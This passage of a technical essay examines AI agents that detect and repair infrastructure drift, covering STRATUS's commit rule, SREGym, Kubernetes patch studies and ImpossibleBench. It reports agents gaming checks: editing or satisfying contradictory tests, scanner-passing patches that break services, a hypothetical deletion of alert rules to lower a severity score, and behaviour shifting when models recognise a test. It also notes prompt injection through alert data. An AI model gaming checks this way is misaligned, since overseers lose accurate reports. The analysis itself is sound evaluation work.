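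The Linux Foundation, describing a webinar on Harness's tools, says the agent "automatically opens a fix PR" when it detects drift. According to the documentation, a person has to start each run.

Because the Harness agent writes code only for adopting a change, a team in a hurry may find it easier to keep drift than to question it. Other tools can help with either reverting or adopting a change. env zero's product could already revert changes, and *New in Drift Remediation* (2025) announced pull requests for adopting them. Microsoft's *Git-Ape*, a workflow template for GitHub, has an AI agent open two draft pull requests, one to revert the drift and one to adopt it. A person merges one of them or closes both.

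This makes the choice clear, but each pull request covers a whole deployment. If Suri's three changes were in one deployment, the first pull request would undo the move to S1, and the second would keep TLS 1.0. A related Microsoft tool lets the user decide on each setting separately and can record a change as known drift, which stops further alerts about it.

Git-Ape ranks the changes differently from the agent in Suri's demonstration. It treats a weaker TLS version as critical and a change of plan as only a warning. It waits to report drift until two consecutive checks have found it, to avoid unnecessary alerts. With the default daily schedule, a port opened just after one check could go unreported for almost two days.

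### Evidence that the owners want a change

With any of these tools, a person or an agent still has to judge whether the owners want a change. The API logs that Yang and colleagues use do not record why a change was made. Five kinds of evidence can help, but all of them can mislead.

A change by the engineer on call is more likely to be legitimate than one by an unknown account. But in Suri's demonstration, one account made all three changes, and the agent advised undoing two of them. The logs can also be incomplete. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of posts about the product, Activity Log goes back only 90 days and does not cover IIS web server settings inside a Windows machine. When Azure SRE Agent works in Amazon's cloud, the session name in the log identifies the agent but not the investigation, so it doesn't show why the agent made an API call.

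An open incident may explain why someone changed a setting at night, but the timing could be a coincidence. The engineer in the demonstration lowered the TLS version during the incident, but the agent concluded that the change was unrelated to the slow responses. An intruder could also open a port during an incident, and an agent with a rule against reverting emergency fixes might leave it open.

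AI models often have trouble working out what caused an incident. The closest independent test is Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), in which models examined records of 59 Kubernetes incidents and had to name the components responsible. A model scored zero on an attempt if it missed any of them and lost points for naming others. Some models lost points for naming symptoms that merely appeared at the same time as the fault. The best model in the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%, though newer models may do better. The benchmark did not test either product or whether models can decide to keep a change.

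An engineer can record the reason for a change in a ticket, for example that port 22 must stay open until Friday for one address. But engineers may not write a ticket during an emergency, and a ticket can stay open long after the need has passed. In the demonstration, the engineer left only the two tags, which gave no reason, and the agent advised removing them. Written explanations are also easy to fake. Microsoft's *HTTP Triggers* explains that data in an incoming alert becomes part of the agent's prompt. Suri's prompt included a message from the Terraform run, so anyone who could write that message could try to influence the agent.

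The agent can judge a change's **effect on security** without guessing anyone's motives. Few owners want weaker encryption, so if a change allows TLS 1.0, reverting to TLS 1.2 is usually right. But an engineer may have allowed TLS 1.0 because an old device could not connect without it, and an immediate revert would cut that device off. The agent could first check whether anything still connects with the old version. A change with no obvious effect on security, such as an edited tag, can also matter, because some companies use tags to decide which automatic scripts run on a machine.

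The decision to revert depends partly on **whether the change still serves its purpose**. The engineer moved to S1 for more computing power, but Microsoft's price lists give reason to doubt that it provided any. Performance measurements would be better evidence if they covered the right period. For example, a memory limit that seems too high at noon may be barely enough for a job that runs at midnight. The research system STRATUS measures a system's health to decide whether to accept a repair.

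### When to revert, adopt or ask

The agent also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented costs, and does not come from either vendor. Let `p` be the probability that the owners want the change. Reverting a wanted change costs `R`, adopting an unwanted change costs `A`, and asking a person costs `C`. The expected cost of each choice is:

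- Revert: `p × R`
- Adopt: `(1 - p) × A`
- Ask: `C`

The agent chooses the lowest. Suppose `A = 50`, `C = 2`, and `R = 100` because undoing an emergency fix could bring back an outage.

| Probability that the owners want the change | Cost of reverting | Cost of adopting | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 49.5 | 2 | Revert |
| 0.90 | 90 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.5 | 2 | Adopt |

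With these values, the agent should revert the change if `p` is below 0.02, adopt it if `p` is above 0.96, and otherwise ask. When `p` is 0.90, the owners probably want the change, but asking is still better than a one-in-ten chance of writing a mistake into the code.

The rule works well only if `p` is well calibrated, meaning that the owners want about 99% of the changes to which the agent assigns a probability of 0.99. If they want only 90%, then over 100 such changes the agent would adopt ten unwanted ones at a total cost of 500, while asking every time would have cost 200. Overconfidence that changes are unwanted costs even more. If the agent assigns 0.01 to 100 changes and the owners want ten of them, reverting them all costs 1,000, compared with 200 for asking.

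Slow replies also narrow the range of `p` in which the agent should ask. Suppose each hour of waiting adds 0.5 to the expected loss from asking. If the engineer is asleep and replies after eight hours, that loss reaches 6, and the range shrinks from 0.02–0.96 to 0.06–0.88. At `p = 0.90`, the agent should then adopt the change, with an expected loss of 5. The agent would therefore make more decisions alone, with weaker evidence, when nobody is available to correct it.

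The harm from waiting depends on the change. Leaving the application on S1 overnight costs less than $1 extra, but leaving port 22 open to the whole internet could let an intruder in. An agent can sometimes make waiting safer without deciding whether to keep the change. It could limit the port to the engineer's address, for instance, or block unrelated `apply` runs until someone replies.

The calculation also assumes that the person answers correctly. If reviewers make the wrong choice 5% of the time, the cost of asking at `p = 0.90` rises to 6.75, even with an immediate reply:

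`2 + 0.05 × (0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 50) = 6.75`

Adopting the change would then do less harm on average. Reviewers who can see the relevant logs and incident records are less likely to make such mistakes, so an agent that gathers this evidence can be useful even if it never makes a repair.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of action that the team always approves. For drift, that is probably too short. With the original costs, adopting changes automatically is worthwhile only if the owners do not want fewer than 4% of them. If the agent were wrong 4% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of making 74 correct recommendations in a row:

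`0.96^74 ≈ 0.049`

A team would therefore need about 74 correct recommendations in a row to adopt a change before it could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4%. For automatic reverts, where the limit is 2%, it would need about 149. Few teams are likely to see that many similar changes in a month. An approval also doesn't prove that the recommendation was right, since the reviewer may not have checked it.

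## STRATUS: accepting a repair when measured health does not worsen

An agent can judge a repair without a record of the right settings by measuring whether the system works better afterward. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for Kubernetes that does this. STRATUS detects a failure, looks for the cause, attempts a repair and undoes the repair if it does not help, without asking a person. The researchers, from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025.

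Terraform accepts a memory limit if it matches the code, while STRATUS would accept any limit that lets the service recover. During an outage, STRATUS's test is probably closer to what the owners want, but it covers only the problems their monitoring measures.

Four agents share the work. The detection and diagnosis agents may only read from the system. The mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and the undo agent restores the earlier state if necessary. The first three use a language model, while the undo agent currently follows a fixed procedure.

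### A score for the severity of a failure

Chen and colleagues give each state `s` of the system a severity score:

`μ(s) = w1 × |A| + w2 × |V| + w3 × |L|`

Here `|A|` is the number of active alerts, `|V|` is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to users, such as a maximum response time), and `|L|` is the number of unhealthy machines, used as a measure of lost capacity. The positive weights `w1`, `w2` and `w3` set how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

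The choice of weights can decide whether a repair counts as an improvement. Suppose a system has four alerts, one broken agreement and one unhealthy machine. A repair clears three of the alerts and restores the machine, but it breaks a second agreement. With invented weights of 1, 5 and 3, the severity falls from 12 to 11:

`Before: 1×4 + 5×1 + 3×1 = 12`

`After: 1×1 + 5×2 + 3×0 = 11`

If a broken agreement counts as 8 instead of 5, the severity rises from 15 to 17, and the same repair counts as making things worse. The formula also counts all alerts equally, so a warning about a slow disk adds as much to the severity as a warning about lost data.

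### The commit rule

STRATUS treats a repair as a transaction, a group of commands that it either keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. Record the state of the system before the repair.
2. Run the commands in order.
3. Measure the severity again. If the system is still available and `μ(after) ≤ μ(before)`, keep the changes, which is called committing. Otherwise abort, and have the undo agent restore the recorded state.

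The rule assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, and that a repair contains at most `K` commands. STRATUS sets `K` to 20, a limit chosen after tests in which agents gained little from more than 15 steps.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with repairs like these:

| Repair | Severity before | During the repair | At the end | Decision | Severity afterward |
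|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop placing programs on a machine, move its existing programs elsewhere, then adjust the number of copies | 12 | 18 | 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Stop all copies of a service, switch to a faulty software image, then start three copies | 15 | 24 | 30 | Abort and undo | 15 |

The first repair temporarily makes the system worse because moving programs interrupts them. A rule against any temporary harm would have blocked this good repair, so STRATUS compares the system's condition only at the start and end. In the second repair, the new image does not work and the severity doubles. The undo agent restores the old image, and the severity returns to 15. The service is still broken, but no more than before, and the mitigation agent can try another repair.

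In the paper, the values of 18, 24 and 30 are "hidden" only from the other agents. Users would notice them, because the second repair leaves the service with no running copies for a time. The limit of 20 commands shortens such periods but does not cap their length, because a single command can take minutes to have its full effect.

### Why visible severity cannot exceed its starting value

Let `b` be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity is never above `b` except while a repair is in progress. The proof is a short induction:

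- **Start:** the severity equals `b`, so the claim is true.
- **Next step:** suppose the severity is at most `b` now. If an agent only reads from the system, nothing changes. If a repair commits, `μ(after) ≤ μ(before) ≤ b`. If a repair aborts, the undo agent restores the state before it, where the severity was at most `b`.

The claim therefore holds after any number of steps. The proof depends on the assumptions about a single writer and exact undo, but not on the limit on the number of commands, which only restricts how much can go wrong before the next measurement.

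The proof also assumes that the system does not change while agents read from it. In a real outage, the original fault may spread while the diagnosis agent reads the logs, and the severity can then exceed `b` without any error by STRATUS. The guarantee is better understood as a limit on the harm STRATUS itself adds.

The lock has a similar gap because it applies only to the agents in STRATUS, not to engineers or autoscalers. If an engineer raises a memory limit while STRATUS is editing the same service, and STRATUS then aborts, restoring the recorded state could erase the engineer's change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for handling several agents making changes at once.

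Chen and colleagues write that severity "decreases monotonically", but the rule also accepts a repair that leaves severity unchanged. An agent could change one setting after another without affecting the severity score, and each change would remain as drift from whatever configuration code the owners keep.

### How STRATUS undoes a repair and decides to stop

Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected object's current state on a stack, a list from which a program removes the newest item first. In one example, the mitigation agent deletes a Pod and then edits a service called "geo" twice. The undo agent reverses the second edit, then the first, then the deletion. It submits the saved descriptions to Kubernetes, whose controllers change the cluster to match them. The state just before the repair serves as a temporary baseline, even though the system was already failing at that point.

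STRATUS is supposed to reject any action that has no undo operation. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and it refuses to delete a namespace, which is a named group of objects in the cluster. It also blocks commands that wait for typed input. With GPT-4o, about one command in ten would otherwise have left the agent hanging. The agent previews commands before running them where Kubernetes allows it.

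STRATUS uses a stricter standard to decide when it has finished. The alert that reported the failure must have cleared, users' requests must succeed, and components such as Pods must be healthy. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. All its Pods looked healthy, so a check of the Pods alone would have accepted the service, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept looking and installed the right file, and then none of 120 requests failed.

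In the experiments, STRATUS apparently returned to the starting state whenever an attempt failed these checks, even if the attempt had fixed part of the problem. If so, the results below are better evidence about undoing every incomplete repair than about the commit rule in the proof, which would keep a partial improvement.

### Results with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, an IBM benchmark of IT operations tasks. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved nine problems in each.

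| System | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS without retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved only two problems at the first attempt. Retrying without undoing the failed attempt added one more, while retrying after an undo added seven. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair often damages the system further, so the next attempt starts from a worse state. STRATUS could retry up to nine times. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%.

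The test has only 13 problems, and STRATUS solved three more than the benchmark's own agent. The score also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The reported 69.2% comes from a temperature of zero. On the same problems at four higher temperatures, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56%. There are good reasons to avoid randomness in a repair agent, but the reported score is still the best of the five results. The benefit of undoing failed attempts is large enough that I doubt chance explains it.

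Retrying takes time. STRATUS averaged about 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 for the benchmark's own agent. It also cost more, averaging $0.88 per problem compared with $0.21, but one problem that took 152 steps accounted for more than half of STRATUS's total cost.

STRATUS is also prone to false alarms. In AIOpsLab's detection tasks, it reported a fault in all three cases that had none. A repair that follows a false alarm may change settings on a healthy system, and the commit rule will keep those changes if nothing measurable gets worse.

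### Eight problems solved by restarting

Undo made no difference on ITBench because, in eight of the problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing Pods one by one. The program that created the fault did not recognize the new Pods, so the fault disappeared. A standard based on symptoms would accept these repairs, but Chen and colleagues say that restarting Pods may not work in real systems, especially for lasting faults such as a wrong setting or a defective machine. A restarted Pod would read the same wrong setting again.

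By contrast, when they inspected the nine AIOpsLab solutions, they found that STRATUS had fixed either the cause of each failure or the condition that triggered it.

Restarting a program can be a legitimate repair if the failure does not come back. Engineers often restart a program to end an outage and look for the cause later, and Chen and colleagues argue that a good repair does not require knowing the cause. ITBench mostly checks that there are no immediate alerts, so it cannot distinguish a lasting repair from a brief pause in the failure.

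Mistakes also did little harm on ITBench. About 44% of the commands that changed the system in those eight problems were errors that STRATUS easily noticed and corrected on the next attempt, such as switching to a software image that does not exist. The agent can recover from errors like these without going back to the start.

### SREGym: checking the fault as well as the symptoms

Clark and colleagues designed SREGym partly in response to this weakness, and several of them also worked on STRATUS. Of SREGym's 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 are new problems with similar faults in other applications, and 13 cover kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack.

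Each SREGym problem has its own check, which tests whether the fault is gone and whether the system has recovered. The check looks at users' requests, the application's processes and the state of the cluster instead of relying on alerts. SREGym also hides the programs that create the faults, so an agent cannot find them and switch them off. SREGym tests repairs much better than ITBench does, but its checks depend on the researchers knowing which fault they planted, and a team with a real outage sees only the symptoms.

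Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS with two models and also tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated Pod crashing and recovering.

| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, noise | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, noise |
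|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Models newer than these may well do better. Diagnosis also may not need an agent. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that collects evidence from the cluster and has a fast model called Jev choose among possible causes. It passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on a smaller version of SREGym, with a median time of 14.6 seconds, but it does not attempt repairs.

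Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's top repair score in the quiet system. The earlier results make that plausible, though the researchers did not rerun STRATUS without undo. Claude Code, using the same model without undo and retry, scored within three percentage points of STRATUS, so a stronger model may reduce the advantage of undo and retry.

STRATUS scored 17 points lower with noise than in the quiet system, while Claude Code's score held steady. Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS often ran out of time. After a wrong diagnosis, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts in the quiet system but 1.6 with noise.

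The commit rule may also be vulnerable to noise, although the experiment did not test this. Suppose a repair lowers the severity from 12 to 9, but an unrelated Pod crashes just before the measurement and adds 4. The new score is 13, so STRATUS would undo a good repair. It could also keep a bad repair if a disturbance ends during the repair and hides the damage. Measuring several times over a few minutes would help with both problems, but it would leave a bad repair in place for longer.

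### Repairs without a correct diagnosis

In the quiet system, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 62% of the failures it had diagnosed wrongly. These repairs made up about 30% of its successes. Clark and colleagues observed that agents sometimes match a familiar symptom to an action that happens to work. In other cases, an agent sees that the failure persists, drops its first theory and tries another.

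This is fine for someone waiting for a website to come back, but less satisfactory if the team then wants to write the repair into the code. An agent that hasn't identified why the system recovered can't determine which of its changes were necessary, so unnecessary changes may end up in the baseline too.

Agents did worst on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. In the quiet system, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but 17.9% of these 13. Claude Code fell from 60.8% to 28.2% and Codex from 57.8% to 15.4%.

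One of these problems simulates a disk that sometimes fails to read data, which crashes the databases on that machine. The agents did not identify the fault in any of their nine runs in the quiet system. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and never suggested testing the disk.

Another kind is the *metastable failure*, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed. In one case, a hotel booking application gives each internal request 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the system too busy to recover. Agents often found the faulty setting in such problems, but almost never the limit on processor time or memory that made the system vulnerable, because that limit produced no errors of its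 own. No agent explained how the setting and the limit interacted.

Agents sometimes restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the application. By STRATUS's measures, this would be a complete success because the alerts clear and requests succeed. But if the tight limit remains, another traffic surge might cause trouble.

Wrong guesses can also leave unrelated changes behind. In one problem, a component was missing a setting, but STRATUS noticed that a different component had a low memory limit and took that for the cause. When the agent makes this kind of mistake, it raises the limit, which does not fix the real fault. A higher limit will rarely worsen the severity score, so the commit rule alone would let the change stay.

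### Changes that the severity score misses

The port 22 example shows that a health score can miss a configuration change that causes no failure. The following cases are inferences from the design of STRATUS, not results of its tests. Suppose a repair fixes a failing service but also opens port 22 to the internet. Unless someone has set up an alert for open ports, the port adds nothing to `μ`. If the severity falls from 12 to 9, STRATUS keeps the repair, including the open port. If an engineer or an intruder had opened the port earlier, nothing would prompt STRATUS to act, because it starts from a failure and an open port does not cause one.

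Chen and colleagues warn that without undo, side effects that trigger no alerts can build up. Undo removes them when a repair attempt fails, because it reverses everything the attempt changed, but the side effects of a successful attempt remain.

A health score works better for the memory limit in the Argo CD example, which an engineer had raised to 512 MB. If STRATUS put back the 256 MB specified in Git and the service ran out of memory, the severity would rise and STRATUS would restore 512 MB. This works only if the service fails before STRATUS measures the severity.

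The two standards could therefore complement each other, with a health score protecting the service and written rules covering matters such as security and cost. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends independent policy checks before an agent changes anything and a way to roll the change back. It found fairly strong evidence that agents can help with diagnosis, but much less evidence about agents that change configurations.

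Teams would also have to prevent conflicts between the two standards. STRATUS changes the live cluster but does not edit the files in Git, so Flux could revert a successful repair just as it reverts an engineer's manual fix.

### Lowering the score by removing an alert

The formula counts alerts, so deleting the rule that produces an alert lowers `μ` just as fixing the fault would. Suppose a nightly backup has stopped running. This triggers an alert, but users' requests succeed and every Pod is healthy. If the mitigation agent deletes the alert rule, `|A|` falls from 1 to 0, the commit rule accepts the change, and all three checks for finishing pass, even though the backup still isn't running and no alert reports the failure any more.

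The published restrictions on STRATUS do not specifically forbid deleting an alert rule. They block namespace deletion, interactive commands and complicated shell instructions, but do not mention alert rules or monitoring settings. The requirement that every action be reversible would not prevent the deletion either, because an alert rule is easy to restore from a saved copy. Whether the agent could delete one depends on where the team stores its rules and what the agent's account may edit.

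Chen and colleagues report no case of this, and for most failures it would not be enough, because the failed requests or unhealthy Pods would still show. But the restarts on ITBench show that an agent can clear alerts in ways its designers did not intend. A team could prevent the agent from changing alert rules, or record the list of alerts before the repair and count any that goes missing as still active.

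### When undo is not exact

The guarantee also depends on restoring the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard when a repair affects an application's own data or anything outside the system. Kubernetes can recreate a deleted Pod from its description, but not data that existed only in that Pod's memory. If a faulty version of an online shop runs for two minutes before STRATUS removes it, the shop may have charged customers twice or emailed them the wrong receipts, and restoring the old version does not refund the money or recall the emails.

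The proof can still hold after such losses, so they are easy to overlook. It requires severity to return to its earlier value, which may happen even with data missing if the loss triggers no alert, breaches no service agreement and makes no machine unhealthy. Blocking commands that delete data would prevent some of this damage. For a payment or an email, the team needs a separate corrective action, such as a refund, and STRATUS could issue a refund only if it knew that the payment had happened.

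## Kubernetes patches and coding tests: when passing a check counts as correct

Written rules can cover security problems that STRATUS's severity score misses, such as an open port. Security scanners check configuration files against rules, for example that no program may run with administrator rights, and report each violation. An AI agent can rewrite a file until the scanner reports no violations. Similarly, a coding test runs code and compares the result with an expected value, and an agent can edit the code until every test passes.

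A check like this can be flawed in two ways. It may be *incomplete*, so that it misses part of what its owners want, or *alterable*, so that the agent can change the check instead of doing the work. The experiments on Kubernetes settings mostly concern incomplete checks, while those on coding agents also cover alterable ones.

### Repairs judged by three scanners

Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, tested six language models on 10,000 Kubernetes configuration files containing 13,495 distinct security problems. They gave the models progressively more help:

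1. The faulty file alone.
2. The file and the type of problem, such as a missing network policy.
3. The file, the type and a description of the problem in plain language.
4. All of this, plus a program called Kubecurity that repairs the structure of the file before and after the model edits it.

A file counted as "corrected" if it was valid under the official Kubernetes schema, which defines the fields a file may contain, and triggered no rule in any of three scanners (Datree, Snyk and kube-score). The table gives the percentage corrected.

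| Model | File alone | With type | With description | With Kubecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.4 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 98.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.7 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 14.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.4 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 97.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 7.7 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 98.0 |

Naming the security problem in the prompt made the biggest difference, partly because the models then wrote far fewer invalid files. When the prompt contained only the file, 30% to 61% of the outputs could not be parsed, compared with about 5% or less when it also named the problem. It isn't obvious why knowing the type of security problem would help a model write a valid file, so the prompts may have differed in other ways too.

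Kubecurity added another 8 to 12 percentage points and almost eliminated the differences between models. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored within two points of GPT-5.4. This suggests that the task, as scored, mostly requires conforming to known rules.

Repairs can also introduce new problems. With Kubecurity, each model introduced between 21 and 127 across the whole set. The published counts for the file alone and for the full description are identical for five models and differ by one for GPT-5.4. This close match looks like a copying error, so it is hard to tell whether the full description reduced the number of new problems.

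Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that a file can meet both conditions and still change how the software behaves, or fail when run. For example, they recommend a setting that stops a program from writing to its main disk. This hinders intruders, but a program that keeps temporary files there will crash. Kubecurity carries a similar risk because it fills in missing required fields with default values and deletes invalid sections. A default value makes the file valid whether or not the owners would have chosen it. In a file that defines several objects, deleting the faulty one could also satisfy the scanners.

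Ghorab and colleagues also compared early and stable versions of 73 projects and found that developers had fixed only 72 of 336 problems, or 21%. Developers fixed 55% of the problems with resource limits and health tests, but 16% of those with access and privileges. The researchers conclude that developers put stability ahead of security. That is probably true in many cases, but some developers may have left a setting alone because the software needed it. For instance, a program that monitors a whole machine may need privileges that a scanner flags.

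### A network rule that satisfies the scanner and cuts off a service

In *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, Shaikh (2026) tested patches on a mock hospital system with 36 services. One service, `prescription-service`, has to call the three that handle patients, laboratory results and the pharmacy.

Suppose a scanner reports that `prescription-service` has no rule limiting its outgoing traffic. By default, Kubernetes lets it contact anything, so an intruder who took it over could reach the rest of the system. A model that sees only this finding might write a standard patch:

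```yaml
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: prescription-service
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress: []
```

"Egress" means outgoing traffic, and the empty list at the end allows no destinations. The file is valid, the service now has a network policy, and the finding disappears. The program keeps running, but it can no longer look up a patient or send an order to the pharmacy.

| Outgoing traffic allowed | Scanner | Needed calls | An intruder's other calls |
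|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no policy) | Reports a finding | Work | Work |
| Nothing | Passes | Fail | Fail |
| Everything (written as a policy) | Passes if the rule only requires a policy to exist | Work | Work |
| The three services and DNS | Passes | Work | Fail |

The last row includes DNS because `prescription-service` normally has to look up the other services' addresses by name. A patch that listed only the three services could therefore still break all three calls.

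### What the call records added

Shaikh, who works at the monitoring company Dynatrace, built KuTIE, a system that gives a model data from the running cluster. The data includes which services call each other, which ports they use, and which stored passwords and settings each service's account may read. He planted 31 findings and gave each to four models twice, once with this data and once with only the scanner's text and the current settings. For 25 of the findings, a correct patch generally needed a value from the live cluster. For those 25, the models produced correct patches in 78 of 100 attempts with the data and 11 of 99 without it (he excluded one failed attempt).

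| Kind of finding | Correct without cluster data | Correct with cluster data |
|---|---|---|
| Network rules | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Passwords built into the software image | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Passwords in plain-text settings | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Low-level system privileges | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Storage | 0 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Access roles | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Pod security and image origin | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

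The test's design explains part of this gap. Shaikh chose findings whose correct patch depends on a value in the cluster, so a model without that data could succeed only through luck or a stray hint. The exception is pod security and image origin, where the finding's text is enough for a correct patch. That category supplied 8 of the 11 successes without cluster data. On the other findings, the models got 3 of 91 right without the data and 73 of 92 with it. Shaikh also gave each model a single prompt, whereas an agent with tools could look up the missing values itself.

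All 88 incorrect patches written without cluster data cleared the scanner's finding, so all of them would have passed if that were the only test. Some referred to a password store that did not exist, which would stop the program from starting. Others blocked all network traffic, as in the example above.

Giving the models more information did not always help. One finding required only a note recording where a software image came from. When the prompt included the image's identifier, three of the four models also pointed the service to a different image, which would have broken its connections to two other services. With access roles, the models often had the exact name they needed but omitted or paraphrased it. Shaikh suggests copying such names into a template automatically or comparing the patch with the supplied data, which seems an easy improvement.

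A longer prompt alone made no difference. For the six findings whose text contained everything needed for the patch, the models got 23 of 24 patches right with or without cluster data.

### How the study caught harmful patches

Shaikh first used the running cluster to establish what each correct patch had to contain, then used a program to inspect the text of every patch. He did not judge patches by whether the services still worked afterward. This method is consistent, but it can reject a working patch just because it allows more than necessary. It also requires someone to know the answer beforehand.

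For real use, KuTIE first checks that Kubernetes would accept the patch, without applying it. A rule that blocks all traffic would pass this check because it is valid. KuTIE then estimates which calls the patch would break, and either applies it or sends it to a person. Shaikh describes this second check but does not measure how many harmful patches it stops.

The safeguard can protect only recorded calls, and by default KuTIE records them for five minutes. If `prescription-service` sends a report to an archive once a month, the records will probably omit that call, and a patch based on them will block it. The failure may go unnoticed until the next report is due. Recording for longer would help, but call records, like NSync's logs, do not show what the owners want. If an intruder is already sending data out through a service, a rule built from observed calls could allow that traffic.

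### Tests that contradict the specification

Researchers can give a coding agent a check that is definitely wrong and see whether the agent follows it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two established benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a specification might imply that a function should return 2 while the test expects 3. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

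The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions told them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Passing any task required breaking these instructions, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

On 349 one-off tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. All are 2025 models or older versions of current ones. The rates were much lower on small, self-contained programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

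Some of the agents counted as cheating wrote code to satisfy the incorrect test, which produces faulty software. Others edited the test, sometimes so that it matched the specification again, which could leave the software correct. An agent that does this may be right about what the owners want, but it lacks the authority to change the test. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the conflicting tasks mainly by editing tests, so their cheating rates may overstate how often they would have delivered faulty code.

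Zhong and colleagues tried several countermeasures:

- **Stricter instructions.** On the small conflicting problems, a prompt telling the agent to stop and explain a faulty test cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger projects the same approach did much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.
- **Read-only tests.** The researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so edits had no effect. This worked well for Opus 4.1, which relied mostly on edits, but models could still pass in ways that left the test files alone. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to normal.
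- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer see what the tests expected.
- **A way to report a conflict.** The agent could end the task by asking for human help. On the larger conflicting tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a much smaller effect on Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped slightly.
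- **Review by another model.** Two Claude models reading the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger projects.

The option to report a conflict is the most useful of these for repair agents, because it gives them an honest way to finish an impossible task. An agent that has to keep trying until the test passes can finish such a task only by cheating.

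### Results on newer models

Later models generally do better on such tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special instruction and 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

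*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results on tasks designed to offer a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut about 10% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cases came from two tasks. The shortcuts include more than editing tests, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

In one of the tasks, adding a sentence saying the environment was part of a test of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A low score may therefore partly reflect the model recognizing a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such recognition shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has said little about how much the behavior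 changes or in which direction.

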